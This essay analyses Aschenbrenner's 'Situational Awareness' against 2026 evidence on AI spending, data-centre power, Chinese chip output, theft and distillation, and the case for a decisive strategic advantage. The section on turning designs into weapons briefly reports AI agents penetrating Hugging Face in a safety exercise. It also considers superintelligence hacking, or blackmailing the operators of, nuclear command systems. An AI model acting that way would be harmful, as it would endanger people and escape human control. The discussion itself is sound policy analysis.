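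Spending has kept up with Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). FactSet (2026) projected that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would together spend more than $690 billion in the 2026 financial year.

Neither total is directly comparable with his $500 billion, though both are much higher. The companies' capital spending also pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and the totals leave out smaller cloud companies and governments. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure and reports that investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. With GDP a little above $30 trillion, that is more than $400 billion a year in the United States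 alone. A world total of about $500 billion therefore looks accurate, and perhaps slightly low.

The next doublings are less certain. In the Reuters figures cited by The Next Web, capital spending at the five companies rises by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027. Dubach puts 2026 spending at the four largest at $610 billion to $665 billion, roughly 70% above 2025, which implies $360 billion to $390 billion in 2025. Together these estimates suggest a little over $900 billion in 2027. That is close to Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion, but it includes spending on things other than AI. Investment would then have to double within a year to meet his forecast for 2028.

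These companies can no longer pay for such growth from their own operations. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and cash from operations by 23%, according to the Epoch AI analysis described in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from*. Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this had begun by the second quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March.

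If spending and cash flow are both about $730 billion in 2026 and keep growing at those rates, the companies will spend $2.1 trillion in 2028 and generate $1.1 trillion in cash. Lenders and shareholders would have to supply the other $1 trillion that year. They have been willing so far. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic for Epoch AI, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

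Demand for computing has grown quickly at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Its suppliers therefore have a large customer as well as forecasts of demand, although Anthropic also depends on investors.

### Permits and politics

Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made" (p. 85). He blames climate commitments, environmental reviews, utility regulation and slow approval of transmission lines. He wants natural gas or broad deregulation, including federal help with land and exemptions from environmental review. He fears that companies will otherwise build in Middle Eastern autocracies, whose rulers could steal the models or seize the data centres.

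This argument shows that governments could remove the obstacles, not that they will. Many announced projects never get built as planned. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It therefore predicts that the industry will use about 25% of the planned power.

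Developers of the largest proposed data centers still plan to generate all their power off-grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). This avoids waiting for a grid connection but adds to demand for turbines.

Some construction has also gone faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reported that Meta's Hyperion cluster, with more than 1.5 GW, would be ready in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now projects that the site will reach about 1.6 GW in 2028.

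His warning about the Middle East was partly right. Most of the largest sites are still in the United States, but North America's share of proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42, would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, nearly twice the size of Colossus 2.

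### What has kept pace and what remains

Aschenbrenner's cluster forecasts for 2024 and 2026 were remarkably accurate. The table compares them with Epoch AI's estimates of the largest single sites.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest site by computing power | Largest site by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | 100,000 at Colossus 1 in September | No comparable figure |
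| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | 1.1 million at Colossus 2 | 1,037 MW at New Carlisle |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | 3.7 million planned at Hyperion | 2,263 MW planned at Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin |

The power figures cover only computing hardware, and they are estimates. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are too close to rank with confidence.

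A site is also not the same as a training cluster, because the largest training run may use much less than a full site, or several sites at once. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, for example. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and serving customers.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of AI's total power use in 2026, 5% of US electricity production, also holds up. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw 19.6 GW and typically run at 60% to 80% of capacity. In September 2026 a slightly smaller sample covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Scaling up from that share suggests that AI draws roughly 25 to 35 GW worldwide, equal to 5% to 7% of US electricity production.

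The forecast for 2028 is in more doubt, because Epoch AI lists no site larger than Colossus 2 before October 2027, and the largest one planned for January 2028 has little more than a third of the computing power he forecast. Companies can still start projects that would open in late 2028, since some sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued from Colossus 2's 1.1 million, the record would pass 10 million in spring 2028 and 100 million in spring 2030, on his schedule.

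Power is further behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. At that rate, a site would reach 10 GW during 2029 and 100 GW around the start of 2032. More efficient chips explain part of the gap between the two trends and make the lower power figure less of a problem for his forecast.

The trillion-dollar cluster would be two orders of magnitude larger than today's largest sites. It would contain 100 million H100-equivalents, while the whole world had a little over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A single company or consortium would have to spend more on one cluster than the five biggest spenders were due to invest in total in 2026. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times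 more slowly after 2027–2029.

The deadline for deciding to build the cluster's power stations is also close. Epoch AI estimates that power stations on this scale take three to five years from that decision, so a cluster opening in 2030 would need it by 2027.

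## China as the only near-peer rival

American companies may struggle to build the power stations for a trillion-dollar cluster in time, and Aschenbrenner thinks China would find this much easier (p. 100). This is one reason he treats China as a near-peer, a rival close enough to overtake the leader or cancel its lead. He makes four claims (pp. 130–134): China can make enough AI chips, it can outbuild the United States in electric power, it can steal American algorithms and models, and its leaders will mount an all-out AGI effort once they grasp what is at stake. Readers can test the claims about chips and power against public data. The claim about theft rests on a judgement about security, and the claim about China's leaders is a political assumption.

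"Situational Awareness" does not describe China as close to the leading American companies in 2024. It says China's best models matched only those of the second tier of American companies, and that many were near-copies of open American designs. It compares China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later (p. 133).

### Chips

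Chipmakers label their production processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. By 2024 SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make 7 nm chips. Aschenbrenner argues that 7 nm is good enough, because Nvidia's A100 was also a 7 nm chip (p. 131). Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes, cost about $17,000 and performed like an A100. Nvidia's H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000. On these figures, the same computing power cost 2 to 2.6 times as much on the Chinese chip. Aschenbrenner's own estimate is two to three times.

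He adds that China could accept higher production costs, because most of Nvidia's price is profit. Producing the processor, its memory and its packaging costs less than 20% of that price, and chips make up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre (p. 132). By these figures, chip production is at most 12% of a data centre's cost, and tripling it would raise the total by at most 24%.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of the price penalty has held up fairly well. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300. Assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two are level on memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) per dollar.

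The number of chips is a much bigger problem for China. Aschenbrenner called it a "critical open question" (p. 131). Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each of its memory sources could support.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in volume | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory left from the foreign stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
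| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million |

These chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

SMIC's factories are no longer the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of processors. Production is still slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, while TSMC takes three for similar processes.

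High-bandwidth memory is scarcer. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wondered why the United States still let China buy it (p. 131). The United States restricted those exports in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million units. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, a tenth of the number Aschenbrenner forecasts for a single cluster that year. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it would produce 12 million to 18 million in 2030, while the trillion-dollar cluster he forecasts would need 100 million.

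Other assessments differ widely from this one, in both directions. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's. Even so, Huawei's output would have to grow about 26-fold to reach Nvidia's 2026 level.

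### Imports, smuggling and shares of world compute

China uses foreign chips as well as its own. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The smuggling estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the missing shipments reported in indictments and press investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that investigators detect roughly a quarter of the smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. Neither method includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

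The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a national total of around 2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2. If the government could pool every chip in the country, it might attempt a very large training run, but it would have to take the chips from their current users and connect several incompatible types.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 10% to 15%. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put it at 15% in May 2025, against about 75% for the United States. Those figures come from a list of known clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese entries are lower bounds because China discloses little. A method based on customs records and domestic production avoids some of this problem. It attributes about 10% of the computing power added since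 2022 to China and 72% to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

American policy could change these shares quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if China imported 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The United States has loosened its export rules on the H200, but sales have been minimal.

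### Power

Aschenbrenner writes that in a decade China built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew (p. 132). The gap has since widened. China's National Energy Administration reported that capacity rose by 14.6% in 2024 to about 3,350 GW, an increase of roughly 430 GW, or about a third of all American capacity. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which would need storage or backup to run a cluster day and night, but the increase still supports his claim that China can build faster.

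Less efficient chips use up part of China's power advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computing hardware. That is 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times as much as at Colossus 2. At that rate, a cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would need 210 GW rather than 100 GW. China adds enough capacity to make even that conceivable, so a lack of power is unlikely to stop it.

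A shortage of chips is more likely than a shortage of power to hold China back, so Aschenbrenner's view that power is the tightest limit looks wrong there until at least 2030. China's Horinger site has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and less than the largest American cluster had in September 2024.

One view in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* is that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips, and power shortages might be slowing American construction. Epoch AI also thinks China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. If so, Aschenbrenner's fear of being outbuilt fits a race in the 2030s better than one that ends in 2028.

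### What algorithmic secrets are worth

Theft could make China's chip shortage matter less. Aschenbrenner thinks the methods for training models already need protection, while a finished model's weights will matter most once a model can automate research (pp. 93–96). The leading American companies had stopped publishing their methods by 2024. He expects them to be years ahead by default, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. That corresponds to a lead of two to four years if algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year.

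Aschenbrenner compares leaks of AI methods with the export controls, which he thinks raise the cost of computing power for Chinese companies about threefold. The United States gives up a great deal of revenue through these controls. Leaking methods equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power would outweigh their effect.

Aschenbrenner is scathing about security at the companies. He writes that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks (p. 96). Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 is the minimum for a chance against the most capable states (p. 94). One security expert told him that even after a crash security programme at a private company, China could probably steal the weights if it made that its top priority (p. 98). He wants data centres with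 no outside network connection, strict vetting of staff and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.

Such measures slow research. He replies that a company that loses 10% of its speed may fall behind its competitors, but the country is better off if they all accept the delay (p. 100). This is a good argument for a common rule. It also implies that competition between American companies is one reason their secrets are exposed.

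The main objection is that methods are useless without tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing the work. Aschenbrenner answers that the knowledge has two layers (p. 133). The first is the tacit skill of running large training jobs, which he thinks Chinese engineers already have. The second is the recipe, such as the network's design or the right balance of data and model size, which someone could explain to a rival in a one-hour call.

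Aschenbrenner was right that Chinese engineers can train large models, at least on Nvidia chips. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and it returned to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. A training method that works on Nvidia or Google chips may therefore need a lot of new engineering in China. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, so a stolen method could be less useful to a company with fewer chips.

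### Theft and imitation since 2024

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months (p. 91). That period has passed with no publicly known case of China stealing the weights of a leading American model. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because spies try to avoid detection.

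The essays already describe the best-documented case of theft, in which Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, pasted confidential material into a notes application and exported it as PDF files (p. 92). A US jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows how easily an employee could get material out of a company with good security, but not that a rival could use it to build a better model. Much of what Ding took concerned chips and data centres rather than training methods.

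Reasoning models are a better test of the forecast. Aschenbrenner thought China would remain stuck at the data wall without American methods for getting past it (pp. 95–96). OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but only four months after o1 was announced, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. No public evidence shows that DeepSeek stole the idea, and knowing that such a model was possible may have been enough.

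Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's, is another way to catch up. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of it, and Anthropic says Chinese companies collected millions of conversations with Claude. How much this contributed to Chinese models is still in dispute, since DeepSeek also improved model design. Locking down offices and data centres would do little to prevent distillation, because the imitator can learn from the product that customers use. But distillation requires access to a better model, so it is less useful for overtaking a leader, and imitators could not use it to copy an automated researcher that a company kept for internal use.

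The gap between public American and Chinese models is now much smaller than Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI estimates that models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, but says the result can't be generalised. The unofficial page *US vs China* reports a Stanford HAI figure that puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people choose between models' answers. The lead was at least 17.5 points in early 2023 on the page's measure.

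At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a developer four months behind in algorithmic progress would need 10^(0.5 × 4/12), or about 1.5, times as much computing power to match the leader.

| Lag | At half an OOM a year | At Epoch AI's guess of one OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 7 months | 2x | 3.8x |
| 2 years | 10x | 100x |

These lags reflect computing power, data and distillation as well as algorithms. If they measured algorithms alone, they would imply an American advantage well below Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times. The lags also exclude unreleased models. Companies may use their best systems internally for months, which would make the real lead longer. Still, the public evidence suggests that the American lead was far shorter than the two years he wanted the United States to protect.

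### Whether China's leaders will wake up

Aschenbrenner expects Washington and Beijing to be alarmed by the same events, such as AI that automates software engineering and companies worth $10 trillion (p. 134). He concedes that the Chinese government might prove incompetent or stifle the industry with regulation. He advises planners to "operate under the assumption" that China will make a full effort, which is sensible planning for a bad case. Ten pages later, however, he calls such an effort likely, a claim that needs evidence about China's leaders.

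Chinese policy documents can be read as evidence for or against a drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The evidence for such a drive includes the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, also called for attention to the development of AGI, so the idea had reached the leadership more than a year before "Situational Awareness" appeared.

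Later documents put more weight on applications and on spreading the technology through the economy. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical uses. The numerical targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption. Under the plan, devices and agents that use the new generation of AI should exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could pursue these targets with models slightly behind the best, provided they were cheap and widely available.

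China's treatment of imported chips fits this second reading. Epoch AI notes that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025. A government that expected the decisive breakthrough within two or three years would have good reason to buy every chip it could. Restricting imports makes sense if the government wants to secure customers for Huawei and become independent of American suppliers over a decade. A government with those aims might still want AGI but expect a much longer race.

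Chinese spending also looks modest by American standards. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of the most ambitious Chinese companies, announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. Analysts expected the largest American companies to spend about $730 billion in 2026 alone. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so they have much less revenue to fund a larger build-out.

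The state could make up part of the difference. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes "East Data, West Compute", a national programme to expand computing capacity. A year after it began, China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres. The programme shows that Beijing can organise construction on a huge scale, although most of that capacity was not for training AI models.

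On balance, the evidence up to late 2026 suggests that China is pursuing an ambitious industrial policy rather than the mobilisation Aschenbrenner predicted. This evidence is less informative about what China's leaders would do after a shock, such as proof that an American system had automated AI research. They could change course quickly, but producing the memory and chips needed for an all-out effort would take longer.

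### Why no other country

A near-peer needs computing power, skilled researchers, a supply of chips and a state able to organise the effort. China is strong on researchers and state capacity but weak on chips. Its 10% to 15% of world compute is still far more than any other single rival's share. In a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

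The ratings for the other candidates below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Computing power | Researchers | Chip supply | State capacity for an AGI effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Small | Very strong, but Google owns DeepMind | Imports | Capable, with a limited budget |
| Gulf states | Growing fast | Mostly from abroad | Imports that need US approval | Ample money and energy |
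| France | Small | Strong, including the company Mistral | Imports | Capable, with plentiful nuclear power |
| Japan | Small | Strong in hardware | Important maker of equipment and materials | Capable, but short of cheap energy |
| South Korea | Small | Strong | Leading maker of high-bandwidth memory | Strong industrial policy |
| Taiwan | Small | Strong in chips | Makes almost every leading AI chip | Depends on US protection |

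None of them could plausibly overtake the United States alone by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5%, and all other countries outside the United States 11%. Together, Europe and those other countries would have about as much as China, but most of the important ones are American allies, and Aschenbrenner counts on them to join a US-led coalition.

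South Korea and Taiwan have a different kind of power, since they could end an American lead by withholding memory chips or processors. Doing so would lose them a vital customer and endanger the alliance that protects them.

By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, the Gulf deserves more attention than this comparison suggests, because a country that stole an automated researcher would mainly need chips to run it. If one H100 counts as three A100s, OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates would have the equivalent of a fifth of the 30 million chips he uses to estimate the size of the automated workforce. The UAE would still need American chips and foreign researchers, so it is a weaker rival than China, but a host government that controlled the buildings could become dangerous without being near the frontier itself.

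### The closer race between American companies

The leading American companies are closer rivals to one another than to any Chinese company. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is growing faster than the world's, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and their best models often overtake one another within months.

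This matters for safety because companies would feel pressure to release models quickly even without a foreign rival. If China stopped all AI research, an American company that paused for six months could still lose its position to a domestic competitor. A long lead over China would give the United States time, but no single company could use that time unless its rivals also slowed down. Aschenbrenner expects the government project to solve this by merging the leading companies' efforts.

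Aschenbrenner could reasonably object that American companies share a legal system and a government that can restrain them all, while a Chinese company that took the lead would answer to a different government. Losing the race to China would therefore be harder to reverse, even if the race among American companies is closer.

### Taiwan and the 2027 coincidence

Aschenbrenner notes an "eerie convergence" between his date for AGI and the year by which some observers expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, both around 2027 (p. 140). Taiwan matters because TSMC, according to Stanford HAI, makes almost every leading AI chip. He asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He sees a real chance that the last stage of the AGI race will coincide with a world war.

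The coincidence between the projected dates for AGI and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is weaker than it sounds. "Situational Awareness" bases its Taiwan date on an American assessment that China was on track to be ready to invade by 2027, but China could be ready and still decide not to invade. The AGI date is also very uncertain, so the two events could happen many years apart even if they share a most likely year. The paper's better point is that the AGI race could itself make an invasion more likely, if Beijing came to see Taiwan's factories as the source of a permanent American advantage.

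A war over Taiwan would hurt both countries, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, based on a model that traces chips through each economy. The effect on AI would depend on when the war began. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the United States has 72% of that, it holds about 12 million, against roughly 2 million in China. If a war stopped new supplies to the United States while Huawei kept adding 1 million a year, the output that Epoch AI expects in 2028 with Chinese memory alone, China would need about ten years to close the gap. At the most optimistic estimate of Huawei's output in 2030, China could close it in less than a year. A Chinese government that wanted to win the AI race by cutting off Taiwan's chips would therefore have a reason to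 wait until after 2027.

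## Decisive advantage, the race and the case against a treaty

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead of China because he thinks a lead in superintelligence would be a decisive advantage, enough to disarm every rival. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead in technology and other resources that would let one project dominate the world. He thought that whether anyone gained one would depend largely on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If that took decades, several projects would probably get there at around the same time, but if it took days or weeks, the first project might finish before the second began.

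### Why a short lead might be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War (p. 128). Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was in prepared positions, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth.

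"Situational Awareness" predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade (p. 129), which is more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War, but a lead of six months is worth only five years. For six months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 40 times the normal pace.

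Aschenbrenner nevertheless thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast (p. 130). He relies on the difference between human-level AI and far more capable AI. The first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, even before the leading side had deployed those systems widely. He also imagines small drone swarms that threaten to kill every opposing leader, and biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups.

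Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a lead of a couple of years could probably destroy a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival could use it (pp. 129–130). Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

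Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leading country's power must jump suddenly, because a gradual rise would give rivals time to keep up or interfere. Its new weapons must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because it cannot freely coerce a rival that can still destroy its cities.

### From designs to weapons

The Gulf War is better evidence for the value of a technological gap than for how fast a country can open one. The coalition's lead came from weapons it already had and its troops had trained with. Its aircraft also bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began.

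Superintelligent systems would at first produce only designs. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Building a drone swarm from even a brilliant design takes factories, production processes and a thousand small decisions, and the armed forces must then make thousands more before they can use it. The people making these decisions have conflicting aims and private information, a problem that Fearon thinks greater intelligence would not remove.

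The long waits for gas turbines already show how slow industry can be. A superintelligence might shorten such delays, but it would have to start with existing factories.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to overcome these limits. He suggests that growth could reach tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' (p. 129). Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%. The faster one is 1.6 times as large after two years and about ten times as large after ten. But if the slower one makes the same breakthrough after two years and also starts growing by 30% a year, the ratio stays at 1.6. A two-year head start therefore brings industrial dominance only if the leader uses those years to hold its rival back. It might choose not to, just as the United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, did not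 use its monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb.

Hacking needs no new factories, so the claim about months depends heavily on it. AI agents can already break into real organisations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, an online AI platform, during a safety exercise. Nuclear command systems are a harder target because a government can disconnect them from outside networks, as Fearon recommends. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could instead brainwash or blackmail the people who run the systems.

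### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

A nuclear deterrent works if enough weapons would survive a first strike to destroy some of the attacker's cities. The balance of forces matters much less. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion, and the far larger American arsenal has not forced it to give them up.

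An attacker therefore has to destroy or intercept nearly every weapon. To show what missile defence can do, Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles (p. 128). At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through on average. If each interception were independent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require a success rate of about 99.965% per warhead.

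Nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that an enormous number of things would have to go right the first time. He largely agrees with Edward Geist, who concludes in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare that combining data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon is an intractable problem. However good the computer is, the attacker lacks too much of the information.

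The defender can also respond, for instance with decoys or random movements. Fearon suggests that if missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. That might preserve deterrence, but hidden bombs in cities would create serious dangers.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less willing to set limits on what superintelligence could do. They reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This argument is stronger for the distant future than for the first months. Submarines and warheads already exist and are easy to move at random, so a lead of months is very unlikely to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Whether a lead of several years could do so is speculative.

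Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders might also attack a rival's AI programme because they fear a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" early on, since each side would want to disable its rival's clusters before the rival pulled ahead (p. 140). Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, but they think the risk would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion.

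In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) blame the danger on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient so that an attacker would have less to gain.

### The case against a treaty

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" (p. 137). He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake. Each side would be tempted to race ahead in secret, which he calls "breakout", and would fear that the other was already doing so. He thinks breakout would be too easy for any agreement to last.

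In a footnote, he compares this with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world without nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a country that secretly built some could threaten all the others. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness.

The case against a treaty is only as strong as the case for a decisive advantage, because a treaty can hold if rivals can detect cheating and catch up before the cheater gains that advantage. If a three-month lead were decisive, inspectors would have to find a secret project almost immediately. They would have much longer if it took a two-year lead. Cheating would bring no decisive gain if nuclear deterrents survived.

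It also requires secrecy, which American companies could hardly maintain if their security is as weak as Aschenbrenner thinks. Satellite images can show the largest clusters but not what a data centre is computing. Both countries already have large numbers of AI chips in commercial data centres, and a government could move some of them to a secret project without building anything.

Aschenbrenner's own plan ends in an agreement, which the United States would offer once it was clearly going to win (pp. 138–139). He expects the deal to hold because China could no longer hope to catch up and the United States would have the power to enforce the terms. But nothing would enforce the American side. China would have to trust a country that could disarm it to keep a promise of non-interference, and attacking American clusters might be its last chance to avoid becoming that vulnerable. Aschenbrenner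 sees this danger and would offer the deal partly to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage (p. 139).

"Situational Awareness" presents nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent for the deal it proposes (p. 138). Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the Soviet Union had helped draft it. The treaty was an agreement between armed rivals, neither of which could safely disarm the other, so it is a better precedent for the kind of treaty the paper rejects than for that deal.

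### A two-player game

In a simple game, the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, and the choice depends on how dangerous the race itself is. The payoffs are invented, and the American one comes first in each pair.

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States shows restraint | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether or not China races. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Aschenbrenner's view that the temptation to break a treaty would be too great.

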